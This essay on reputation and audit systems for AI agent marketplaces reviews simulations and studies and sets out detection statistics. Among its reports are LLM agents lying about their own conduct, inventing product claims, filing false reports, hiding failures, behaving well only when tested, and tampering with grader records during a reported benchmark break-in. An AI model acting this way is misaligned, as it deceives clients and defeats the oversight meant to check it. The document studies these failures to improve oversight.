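To use CARP, a platform must know how often buyers complain by mistake and how complaints fall as reputation rises, but it doesn't need to know the truth about any product. If it assumes 5% mistaken complaints when the true rate is 2%, a dishonest merchant whose deceived buyers complain 30% of the time can hide 20% fabrication instead of 10%. If the true rate is 8%, the average honest merchant is over the limit in a typical round. A single limit works only if honest merchants have similarly critical customers,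 and rivals must not be able to fake complaints. Three fake complaints are enough to trigger a penalty for an honest merchant with 100 sales and five mistaken complaints.

Silent buyers are less of a problem if satisfied buyers almost never complain. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's illustration for early eBay, about 3% of disappointed buyers complained. At that rate, if only one satisfied buyer in 1,000 complained, a margin of one half would let a liar hide a fabrication rate of less than 2%. However, each merchant would need about 10,000 sales per round to keep an honest merchant's probability of exceeding the limit by chance below 5%.

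### Avoiding bad agents destroys the evidence about them

An agent with a low score loses customers, so fewer are left to complain about it. In the Cairn simulations by Chard and colleagues, this effect reduced F1, which measures how well the system detected liars, from 1.00 when clients hired at random to 0.07 when they hired only agents with good enough scores.

When clients instead chose agents in proportion to their scores, F1 was still 0.94, because low-rated agents kept getting some work. These results are averages over 100 runs. Honest agents always answered correctly and liars always answered incorrectly, so the outcome gap was 1, the largest possible.

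Cairn's formula explains the collapse. With the simulation's settings, one failure gives a new agent a score of 0.47 and a confidence of 0.17. Both are below the clients' limits (0.5 for score and 0.2 for confidence), and the agent gets no more work. But one failure is too little evidence to identify the agent as a liar. Forgetting doesn't help, because as the failure fades, the score rises towards 0.5 while the confidence falls towards zero.

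For a client, this may be a good result, since the liar gets no more work. For an overseer who wants to know which agents to remove, it is a failure. It is also unfair to good agents that were unlucky early on. Suppose clients stop hiring an agent as soon as its Beta score falls below 0.5, which happens when its failures outnumber its successes. The probability that this ever happens is:

failure rate / success rate

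The probability that clients abandon an agent is 5.3% if it succeeds 95% of the time and 25% if it succeeds 80% of the time. In a market with 100 good agents (95%) and 10 bad ones (80%), clients would abandon about five good agents and two or three bad ones. The other bad agents would stay in business indefinitely.

This bias also occurs when clients merely hire low-rated agents less often. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that if people collect more evidence after a good first impression than after a bad one, their average estimate is too low. This is a version of the hot stove effect, named after the way someone burned by a stove avoids it. People who underestimate something try it less, so they are less likely to correct their estimate than people who overestimate it.

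For example, suppose an agent with a 95% success rate gets two trial jobs. If both succeed, it gets ten more jobs; otherwise it gets one more. Its recorded success rate is then 92.7% on average. This 2.3-point error is larger than the two-point difference between 95% and 93% an overseer might be trying to detect. The error shrinks as the agent's record grows, but only if the agent keeps getting work. Bayesian clients who allow for the number of jobs are right on average across all agents, but Denrell shows that under standard assumptions most of these clients still end up with an estimate below the prior average.

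Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, modelled a market in which each customer pays to check whether a firm suits their needs, and later customers see what earlier ones found. The market eventually settles into a state where customers know some firms' qualities accurately and may never check others again, including some useful ones.

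In the simplest case, with one check that settles everything, a customer checks a firm only if:

estimated chance that the firm is suitable > cost of checking / gain from a suitable firm

If a suitable caterer is worth $50 more than its price and checking a caterer's suitability costs $5, customers ignore any caterer whose estimated chance of being suitable is below 10%. If an AI agent lowers the cost of checking to $1, this threshold falls to 2%. Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper checks improve long-run learning as long as customers can still check the same things as before.

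But more thorough checks can make learning worse. A caterer might fail a check because it is fully booked or because it can't provide a gluten-free menu. If the market records only that it failed, future customers can't tell why, and they may avoid a caterer that would suit them. In the version of the model where a single payment covers all checks, recording the result of each one removes this problem. A registry for agents could do the same by recording why a client rejected an agent.

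A market can also recover lost evidence by paying for test jobs. If clients have abandoned five good agents that succeed on 95% of jobs and two or three bad ones that succeed on 80%, Wald's sequential test would need about 200 jobs in total to tell the good from the bad with 5% error rates. If the bad agents succeed on 93% of jobs, it would need about 4,600.

Evidence about a tool can be hard to find even when it exists. In Cairn's real records of 218 tools and data sources, Chard and colleagues searched for each entry using a description of the task. Entries with mostly negative reviews appeared among the first five results 34% of the time, compared with 72% for other entries. A client who finds no warning about a tool therefore can't conclude that it is safe.

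### Agents that turn bad

Chard and colleagues also simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn caught 95% of them before the simulation ended, and caught the rest in longer runs. Once detected, an agent got little work, so the evidence against it faded. Clients then began to hire it again, and it gave wrong answers to new clients before Cairn detected it again.

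A sudden change from always right to always wrong is the easiest kind to detect. With Cairn's three-day half-life and ten ratings a day, the score never reflects enough ratings to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 93% one. The 95% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to an operator that switches to a slightly worse model.

### When the raters lie

In another of Cairn's simulations, some agents gave every other agent the lowest rating. These agents caused almost no false positives while they were a small minority, but once they made up nearly half of the raters, nearly all honest agents looked bad. Cairn detected groups of bad agents that praised one another, but only while those groups were in the minority.

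The limit of about one half comes from the large gap between good and bad agents' outcomes in the simulation. An honest agent there always succeeds, so its average rating stays above 0.5 until half its ratings are false. If good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, the best cutoff between them is about 89%, and a good agent falls below it once about 6% of its ratings are false bad ones. If bad agents succeed 93% of the time instead, 1% is enough.

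False praise is less effective than false complaints. To lift a bad agent with an 80% success rate above the 89% line, about 45% of its ratings have to be false. Most honest ratings are already positive, so one more positive rating changes the average much less than a negative one does.

### Giving raters a reputation

A system can reduce the influence of lying raters by tracking how reliable each one is. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), using three simulated environments where agents advertised products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishing ground. Half the agents were bad, and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. When every report led to removal, bad agents trained on unrelated harmful data filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

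Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports before removing anyone, and gave each reporter a Beta score:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused agent, and the model checks the accusation once that score reaches 0.67. One report from a new reporter is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the reporter's reliability drops to 0.50, and a second reporter has to support its next accusation to trigger a check.

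A reporter can exploit this rule by mixing true and false reports. It can make 100 false reports out of 300 and still finish with a reliability no lower than it started with. Ye and Steinhardt's stricter version, EscRepVote, counts the first false report as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on, which lowers the limit to nine false reports out of 300.

The comparison covered 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. The measure is 1 if a rule removes agents at random and higher if it removes bad agents faster than good ones. EscRepVote scored between 1.8 and 4.5 and was among the two best rules in 11 of the 12 combinations. A harsher rule, which removed any reporter whose accusation failed the check, scored between 0.7 and 6.8. It worked very well when bad agents filed many false reports, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

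EscRepVote has a similar problem in the long run. Ye and Steinhardt prove that any constant rate of false reports eventually drives a reporter's reliability to zero. An honest reporter with a 5% error rate would fall below its starting value by about its 120th report. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they reveal little about this risk. The proof also leaves out mistakes by the checking model, which would harm honest reporters in the same way. Letting old mistakes fade would help honest reporters, but it would also let dishonest ones make new false reports as their old ones faded.

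### The honest-majority assumption

Ye and Steinhardt's method works without an honest majority because a separate model checks the accusations. Without such a check, a system can only compare raters with one another. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulates agents that vote on which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. Agents with good reputations have more voting weight, and agents gain reputation by agreeing with the weighted majority.

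Johnson acknowledges that the argument for this rule is circular. The conclusion that honest agents will keep most of the voting weight depends on the assumption that they already have it. Suppose three honest and two dishonest agents start with equal Beta scores, and the two groups always vote against each other. After ten votes, each honest agent has a score of 0.92 and each dishonest one 0.08. If three of the five are dishonest, the scores are reversed, because the system gives more power to whichever side starts with the majority.

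Johnson's system performed fairly well in a simulation where only 25% of the 100 agents were honest. About 81% of the entries it accepted were good, compared with 74% under an unweighted majority vote. But the other 75% of agents didn't coordinate. Some approved everything, some malfunctioned, and others copied the voter with the highest reputation, so the result gives little reason to expect the system to withstand a coordinated dishonest majority. Such a majority is easy to create if one operator can register many identities.

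Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more than weighting them by reputation. The share of good entries fell by 8.6 percentage points when votes were visible and by 6.9 points when reputation weights were removed. Hiding votes stops agents from copying one another, so each vote adds more independent evidence.

Johnson's results can't be used to estimate how often a reputation system with sanctions punishes honest agents, because the paper contradicts itself. It gives a false positive rate of 3% to 7% for its sanctions but also states that no agent ever received one.

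Johnson partly avoided the problem of artificial voters by applying the system to real ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X rate corrections to posts. The system matched the programme's own decisions 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. It did slightly better than the majority on notes with few ratings and worse on notes with more than 200. The programme's decisions also come from users' ratings, so matching them doesn't prove that the notes were accurate.

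### Results that depend on the simulator's settings

Even without noise, results can change greatly with details of the simulation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which buyers learn a product's true quality after every purchase. Sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run with reputation alone, and 14.0 when they could also offer a warranty backed by a deposit.

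Lei and colleagues then put sellers under financial pressure and let them exchange messages. Counterfeit sales under reputation alone fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, fewer than with warranties in the first experiment. These changes, meant to test the warranties, thus made a bigger difference than the warranties did. Because they ran each condition only five times, Lei and colleagues treat their results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

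More runs would reduce the effect of chance within a simulation but wouldn't make its assumptions more realistic. Cairn's 100 runs give a precise estimate of how well it detects agents that always fail, but no evidence of how often real bad agents fail. CARP's results also don't show how often real buyers complain by mistake.

Cairn's hiring filter did not keep track of liars even though they always failed and most raters were honest, so the same filter is unlikely to do better in a real market with a smaller outcome gap. Success in such a favourable simulation would be much weaker evidence about real markets, because real agents and raters will be harder to judge.

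A marketplace could replace some of the chosen numbers with measurements. To estimate CARP's complaint rates, it could inspect a random sample of sales and compare the results with the complaints it received. If 30% of misled buyers complain, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 misled buyers. If one sale in ten misleads the buyer, the marketplace has to inspect about 3,200 sales to find that many. From the same sample, it could estimate a 5% rate of mistaken complaints to within about 0.8 percentage points.

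## Whether language model agents behave better when they are rated

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent, or someone who controls it, reacts to the loss of reputation. Human sellers tend to react because they need the income and remember what lost them customers. A language model earns nothing for itself and may have no memory of its previous job, so it may not react.

### The argument from missing identity

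In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation can't govern language model agents because these agents have no lasting self to bear the loss. They describe reputation as a feedback loop in which a community observes conduct, rewards or punishes it, and so changes what the rated party does next.

The feedback loop between reputation and behavior depends on eight conditions. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. Losing reputation must hurt the rated party, and a new identity must be hard to obtain. In humans, Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the body, which persists, suffers and can't easily be copied.

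They call language model agents "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them. Its character is a role that a new prompt can change. In one study they cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it runs, so a penalty does not change them. Copying or deleting an agent also costs almost nothing.

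Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "virtual jail", in which an agent's prompt states that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may apologise and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears once someone clears the prompt. Removing the agent from the market doesn't help either, because an identical copy can start within seconds.

The argument applies to both sorting and deterrence. If agents change constantly, past outcomes can't sort them, and if they feel no loss, penalties can't deter them. But how well sorting works depends on how much agents change. Clients can estimate the success rate of an agent that keeps the same configuration for a few hundred jobs, whether or not it has a self.

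A loss can deter without hurting, because deterrence only requires that expected losses influence whoever chooses the agent's conduct. Pain is one way for that to happen, but a calculation by the model or a decision by the operator could have the same effect.

### When the name stays and the agent changes

Hu and colleagues' objection is strongest when an operator replaces the model behind an established identity. Suppose an agent with 190 successes in 200 jobs switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 80% of the time. Its Beta score starts at 0.95 and takes about 125 more jobs to fall below 0.89, the dividing line between success rates of 95% and 80%. In that time, clients see about 25 failures instead of the expected six. If the agent had built up the same success rate over 2,000 jobs, the fall would take about 1,300 jobs.

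The operator may not know about the change, since companies that offer models over the internet sometimes update them without notice. Outsiders can also change an agent's memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate. A well-rated agent can therefore become dangerous even if its operator has changed nothing.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose configuration binding, which cryptographically links an identity to the exact model, prompt, tools and memory behind it. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained the link should be. An agent's memory changes with almost every job, so under a strict rule it would never build up a record.

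Resetting an agent's score whenever its prompt changes leaves less evidence about each version. An agent that does ten jobs a day and gets a new prompt every week collects 70 outcomes per version. That is enough to tell a 95% success rate from an 80% one, but telling 95% from 93% takes 1,500. A reset also lets an operator erase a bad record by changing one word of the prompt. A registry could prevent this by starting each new version at the old score or the newcomer's score, whichever is lower.

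### A penalty that merchants ignored

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CARP, tested whether language models react to a falling reputation. Thirty merchants competed for six rounds in each simulated market. Their prompts showed their star rating and sales every round and explained that sales depend on reputation, but didn't mention that inventing product features would lower their reputation.

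The experiment had four arms:

| Arm | Penalty for complaints | Extra note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | None |
| Neutral note | No | Review how you organised your last listing |
| Neutral note with penalty | Yes | The same neutral note |
| Score note with penalty | Yes | Your reputation and sales fell, so reverse your last change |

Merchants received the neutral note in the same rounds when their counterparts received the score note. This separates the effect of the note's content from the effect of being asked to reflect at that moment.

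The neutral note changed the share of invented claims by at most 0.04, and adding the penalty had almost no effect. Merchants kept inventing features even though they could see their ratings and sales fall. With the score note and a memory that retained it, the share of invented claims fell by 0.57 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.62 in Llama-3.3-70B, the two open models. It fell by 0.17 in GPT-4.1-mini and 0.34 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two closed models, which had invented less to begin with.

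The results support part of Hu and colleagues' argument. The loss alone didn't correct the merchants. Without the memory, they started inventing features again once their reputation recovered, much like the prisoner in the virtual jail. But three sentences of stored text were enough to make the improvement last, at least for six rounds. A lasting record of the loss can therefore be stored outside the model, as long as nobody deletes it.

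Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty. However, the note tells the merchant to reverse its last change, so the merchants may simply have followed a well-timed instruction. The experiment had no arm in which merchants received the same note without a fall in reputation, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

The note could also mislead honest merchants. With a margin of one half, an honest merchant with 100 sales exceeds CARP's complaint limit by chance in 13% of rounds. Over six rounds, more than half of these merchants could get at least one undeserved note, and some might delete a true claim in response.

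### RepuNet

Other experiments let agents judge one another. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet with 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote assessments of its partner and of its own reputation, decided whether to stay connected to that partner, and could pass on gossip.

The agents played three games, five times each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The other two were about a voluntary energy-saving programme and investments that a partner could misuse. The table gives the share of cooperative behaviour in the last five rounds.

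| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations clearly made a difference here, but it is less clear why. RepuNet prompted agents to judge reputation by honesty and willingness to help, which may have reminded them to be honest and helpful themselves. In the investment game, the prompts also described 10 of the 20 agents as altruistic. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so agents like these might also inflate ratings in a marketplace.

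Hu and colleagues respond that RepuNet works because identities and configurations stay fixed and nobody attacks the system. This limit is fair, but under those conditions an agent without a body or a lasting self can still react to reputation.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told all their agents to maximise their own payoff. Nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 unit for another agent to receive 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could not help its donor in return. Helping could benefit the donor only through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

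Without gossip, where recipients could post a public message about each donor, six of the eight models tested never helped, and the most generous, GPT-4o mini, helped 36% of the time. With gossip, the models helped between 60% and 100% of the time.

Some models also helped more when future payoffs had more weight, meaning a higher discount factor. In theory, helping can benefit an agent only if the discount factor is at least 1/5, the ratio of cost to benefit. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped at a discount factor of 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o mini always helped even at 0.1, so concern for its reputation can't explain its helping. With or without gossip, the reasoning models almost never helped if the agents knew when the game would end.

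DeepSeek's reasoning version thus changed its behaviour in response to a described future loss, without any capacity to suffer. When Zhu and colleagues removed the agents' stored reflections, it still helped every time because it could read the public messages, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping entirely. But the prompt told the agents to be far-sighted, and an operator could just as easily tell them to maximise this week's revenue.

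In a market with six sellers and six buyers, public reviews raised DeepSeek's share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0% to 80%. They made almost no difference for o4-mini, which already delivered high quality 82% of the time, and raised GPT-4o mini's share only from 0% to 13%. The effect of ratings therefore depends heavily on the model, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

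### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Two studies used models from late 2025, and their results are less encouraging for reputation.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play experts and customers. As with car repairs, a customer couldn't tell whether a problem was small or big, and an expert could do too little, do too much or overcharge. Each market had four experts and four customers who traded for 16 rounds, and each condition had 15 markets. In some conditions, customers could recognise experts they had used before.

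Being recognisable had small and inconsistent effects. It often slightly reduced undertreatment and overcharging but increased unnecessary treatment. Instructions to maximise everyone's total income, or to avoid unequal incomes, had a much larger effect, and experts with these instructions rarely defrauded customers.

The result is weaker evidence against public ratings than it seems. Customers saw only their own past dealings, and everyone knew that the market would end after round 16. Under those conditions, standard theory predicts that reputation won't change how self-interested experts behave. In similar experiments with humans, however, reputation had a more reliable positive effect.

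*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to sustain cooperation among six models, including Gemini 3 models. In one-off games, all six consistently defected. Cooperation worked best when agents could sign contracts with binding payments or hand their decision to a mediator. Repeated play with the same partner also encouraged cooperation, but this effect weakened drastically when partners changed, even though agents could see their new partners' past behaviour. Most agents in an open marketplace also have changing partners.

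### Almost no noise in the outcomes

Of these experiments with interacting agents, only the one by Yang and colleagues added noise to the evidence about conduct, through mistaken and missing complaints. Ren and colleagues describe no added noise. In the donation game, the recipient always knew whether the donor had helped, so the outcome gap was 1. The only errors came from false messages sent by the agents, including attackers that Zhu and colleagues planted.

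Noise could reverse the result. With a gap of 0.15, helping would be worthwhile only if a donor lost about 6.7 units from a bad report, but it loses 5 from being refused help once.

Some theoretical models of indirect reciprocity account for errors. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled groups in which players sometimes fail to help by accident or receive the wrong reputation. Cooperation was most stable when players with good reputations helped only if everyone else in the group had a good reputation too. The paper also examined how language models judge such situations. More information made them more punitive, but they didn't follow the full rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) also puts norms taken from language models into a mathematical model with errors. Neither paper shows how agents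 act when their own ratings are wrong.

Such a strict rule would be hard on honest agents. If 5% of them have bad reputations by mistake, then in a group of ten, an agent's nine partners will all have good reputations only 63% of the time.

### Whether the operator can bear the loss

The obvious reply to Hu and colleagues is that an agent doesn't need to care about its reputation if its operator does. When an agent loses clients, its operator loses income and can rewrite the prompt or retrain or replace the model. Companies have no bodies either, but reputation influences how they behave because their owners and employees bear the losses. Hu and colleagues accept this about companies.

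They also accept that the reply works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents delegate work to other agents, because the responsible person may then understand or control little of what happened. In extreme cases nobody is responsible, such as when an agent creates other agents or keeps running after its owner abandons it. Hu and colleagues also warn that a score can draw attention away from operators whom regulators could hold to account.

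For agents with a known operator, the reply is convincing. The four-arm experiment suggests that an operator can greatly change an agent's behavior with a short note, even if the model ignores the penalty. *CoopEval* offers some evidence that replacing models also helps. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs spread, cooperation under their mechanisms rose significantly. Operators who drop unprofitable models would create similar pressure.

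But an operator also has to find out what works. If two prompts have success rates of 95% and 93%, the operator needs about 3,000 ratings for each to learn which is better at 5% error rates. Private tests on tasks with known answers would be faster, and the operator can also inspect logs that clients never see.

Large operators may lose less business when one of their agents behaves badly. If one operator runs half of a market's agents, and clients who leave a bad agent choose another at random, about half of the lost business comes back to the same operator. The penalty then has to be twice as large to deter that operator. Model developers have even less to lose. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents rely on just three model families, so a bad score for one agent will hardly affect the company that trained its model.

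### Learning to look good

An agent that fails on 20% of its jobs can halve its bad ratings by failing half as often or by hiding half of its failures. An operator that retrains the agent to get better ratings rewards both changes, and the agent will tend to learn whichever is easier. Hu and colleagues point to research in which training on human preferences made models flatter users, although nobody had deliberately trained them to.

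Agents actually behaved better in the simulations by Yang and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues checked claims against the product catalogue instead of counting complaints, and Zhu and colleagues counted what agents did instead of what others wrote about them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested letting donors report on their own conduct. The last column of the table gives the share of rounds in which the donor's report was true.

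| Model | Helped, recipients report | Helped, donors also report | Donor's report was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

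Three of the eight models stopped or nearly stopped cooperating when they could describe their own conduct. In one round, Qwen3 reasoned that it could keep its unit and falsely claim to have helped, because later agents might not know which report to believe. With only five runs per model, the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop in cooperation from 94% to 15% is unlikely to be chance. These models ended up with lower payoffs, so lying didn't benefit them in the long run.

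An agent's stated reasons can also mislead an overseer. In another test, Yang and colleagues explained in every round's prompt that invented claims lead to complaints and lower sales. In 27% to 69% of the explanations merchants wrote when CARP penalised them, depending on the model, they blamed a fall in their rating or sales on a claim they had added. Yet about half of the claims they added were still invented.

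As with rating inflation, comparing ratings with independent checks can help show whether agents are behaving better or just hiding bad behaviour better. Inspectors should choose jobs at random, including some with good ratings. The agent must not be able to tell which jobs they will inspect, because some models behave well only when they recognise a test.

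## Error rates an overseer can work with

An overseer, such as a marketplace, an insurer or a regulator, can use a reputation score to choose which agents to audit, decide what each agent may do, or exclude agents altogether. Exclusion requires much stronger evidence than an audit, because a mistaken audit wastes a few hours of an inspector's time, while a mistaken exclusion can put a company out of business.

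### Weighing a false flag against a miss

Acting against an agent makes sense if the harm this is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to do to an innocent agent. That is the case when:

probability that the agent is bad > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Suppose that leaving a bad agent alone costs its clients $5,000. An audit costs $100, a lower spending limit costs a good agent $500 in lost business, and exclusion costs a good agent and its clients $20,000. An audit is then worthwhile if the agent's chance of being bad is above 2%, a lower spending limit if it is above 9%, and exclusion if it is above 80%.

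These thresholds apply only if each measure would prevent the whole loss. If the spending limit would prevent only half the loss, its threshold rises to 17%.

### Why most flagged agents can be good

The probability that a flagged agent is bad also depends on the base rate, the share of bad agents in the population. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents are bad. A score with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the 100 bad agents, but also 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of the 590 flagged agents, only 16% are bad.

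That precision is good enough for choosing which agents to audit. At the costs above, auditing the 590 agents costs $59,000 and prevents up to $475,000 in losses. Excluding them all would prevent the same losses but cost good agents and their clients $9.9 million.

For half of the flagged agents to be bad, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1%. If good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, reaching that rate takes about 61 outcomes per agent instead of 46, by the sample-size formula. If bad agents succeed 93% of the time, it takes about 2,160 instead of 1,500.

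A score's precision depends heavily on the share of agents that are bad. With the original error rates, precision is 95% if half the agents are bad, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, 68% if a tenth are, and 2% if one in a thousand is. High precision in a test population with many bad agents is therefore weak evidence that the score will be precise in a market where they are rare.

### Different cut-offs for different measures

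Precision is an average over all flagged agents, and the agents just past the cut-off are less likely to be bad than the rest. An overseer can work out the probability that a single agent is bad with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds that it is bad by the likelihood ratio of its record. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. If good agents succeed 95% of the time and bad agents 80%, each failure multiplies the odds by 4 and each success by 0.84.

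After 61 jobs, an agent with eight failures has a 7% chance of being bad. The chance rises to 26% with nine failures, 62% with ten and 89% with eleven. Combining these probabilities with the cost thresholds gives a separate cut-off for each measure. The table shows how many of the 10,000 agents each measure would affect.

| Measure | Failures needed in 61 jobs | Good agents affected | Bad agents affected | Precision |
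|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 8 or more | 107 | 94 | 47% |
| Lower spending limit | 9 or more | 32 | 89 | 74% |
| Exclusion | 11 or more | 2 | 70 | 97% |

If bad agents succeed 93% of the time, 61 jobs are far too few to tell them from good agents. The audit rule would select about 830 good agents along with 25 of the 100 bad ones. Exclusion would require 21 failures, and almost no agent of either kind would have that many.

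Failures with a shared cause, such as one faulty software update, give less evidence of an agent's error rate than the same number of independent failures, so an overseer should check what caused them before relying on the count.

Precision also falls as the overseer removes bad agents. After it excludes the 70 worst agents, only 30 bad ones remain. If it then applies the audit rule to a fresh set of 61 jobs per agent, about 21% of the flagged agents will be bad, down from 47%. Excluded agents produce no new outcomes, so they also need a way to appeal or take test jobs.

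### Why a good average reveals little about rare, severe harm

A translation agent might fail on 5% of its jobs, always in ways that cost $10 to fix. A second agent might fail in this way on only 4% of its jobs, but once in 10,000 jobs send a confidential contract to the client's competitor, which costs the client $1 million. The second agent has the higher success rate, 95.99% against 95%, but its expected damage is about $100 per job, compared with $0.50 for the first.

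A long record without severe harm is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. If an agent causes severe harm in a share p of its jobs, the probability of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The longest clean record that still leaves a 5% chance of a harm rate of p or more going unseen is given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ≈ 3 / p

By the rule of three in statistics, an overseer needs about 30,000 jobs without severe harm to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes such harm less than once in 10,000 jobs. An agent that does ten jobs a day would need about eight years to complete them. A hundred jobs without severe harm show only that the rate is below 3%.

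The rule holds only if the agent's behaviour stays the same and somebody notices the harm. If clients discover only one leak in ten, the overseer needs 300,000 apparently clean jobs. If the operator replaces the model after 15,000 jobs, the overseer must start counting again. A clean record on small jobs, however long, can't rule out an agent that waits for a large job to cheat, as the men selling the fake painting on eBay did.

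After a single severe incident, the overseer should also restrict the agent and investigate, but not exclude it yet. Suppose good agents cause such an incident once in 100,000 jobs and bad agents once in 10,000. One incident then raises the probability that the agent is bad from 1% to about 9%. But the cost of a miss is now much larger, because over its next 1,000 jobs a bad agent would cause about $90,000 more damage than a good one. This lowers the threshold for a spending limit to 0.6% and the threshold for exclusion to 18%, and the 9% probability falls between them.

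### What random audits add

Audits can find misconduct that clients overlook. Suppose an agent leaks a document in one job out of twenty, honest agents never leak, and an inspector with access to the logs recognises every leak. Checking 59 randomly chosen jobs gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one leak. Distinguishing the agent's 90% success rate from an honest agent's 95% would take about 290 client-rated outcomes, even if clients noticed every leak and rated it as a failure.

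The advantage of inspecting jobs over relying on ordinary outcomes grows as misconduct becomes rarer. Identifying an agent that leaks one document in a hundred takes about 300 inspected jobs or 5,600 ordinary outcomes. The number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the leak rate. But if only bad agents leak, one confirmed leak is enough to identify one, so the number of inspections grows only in proportion to the rarity of leaks. Detecting harm that occurs once in 10,000 jobs still takes 30,000 inspections.

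Inspections lose much of this advantage if they produce false alarms. If an inspector wrongly reports a leak in one job in a thousand and checks 59 jobs per agent, the inspector will accuse about 6% of good agents. If 1% of agents are bad, only 14% of the accused agents would be bad. A second, independent check of each reported leak would remove most of these errors.

Checking 59 jobs for each of 10,000 agents takes 590,000 inspections. Checking only the 590 agents that the score flags reduces this to about 35,000, but this works only if leaking agents get worse ratings. If leaks don't affect ratings, the flagged group will contain only about 6 of every 100 leaking agents.

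The overseer therefore has to choose some agents to audit at random, regardless of score. These audits also help the overseer estimate the base rate of bad agents, which every calculation above requires. If 300 randomly chosen agents all turn out to be good, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of agents are bad.

Random audits can also deter misconduct while penalising honest agents less. If inspectors check 1% of jobs and always judge them correctly, the penalty has to be 100 times the gain from cheating, and honest agents lose nothing. A noisy score with an outcome gap of 0.01 requires the same penalty, but honest agents then lose an average of five times the gain from cheating on every job through bad luck.

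### What verified outcomes and incident records add

Verifying outcomes removes errors by raters. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a client can run software to check whether a coding agent's code is correct, even without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. If such a test replaces the AI judge that accepts 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the overseer needs 46 outcomes instead of 190. The test doesn't help with harm it wasn't designed to find.

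An agent must not be able to alter the results used to score it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that they also tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader. A reputation system that computes scores from logs an agent can edit would be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering.

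An incident record lists harmful events separately and weights them by severity, so 10,000 good translations can't hide a leaked contract. But these records depend partly on chance. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss on each job has a 37% chance of a clean record after 10,000 jobs.

An overseer can estimate an error rate sooner by pooling the incidents of agents that run the same model. If 200 agents each do ten jobs a day, they reach 30,000 jobs in 15 days, although the pooled record can hide one careless operator.

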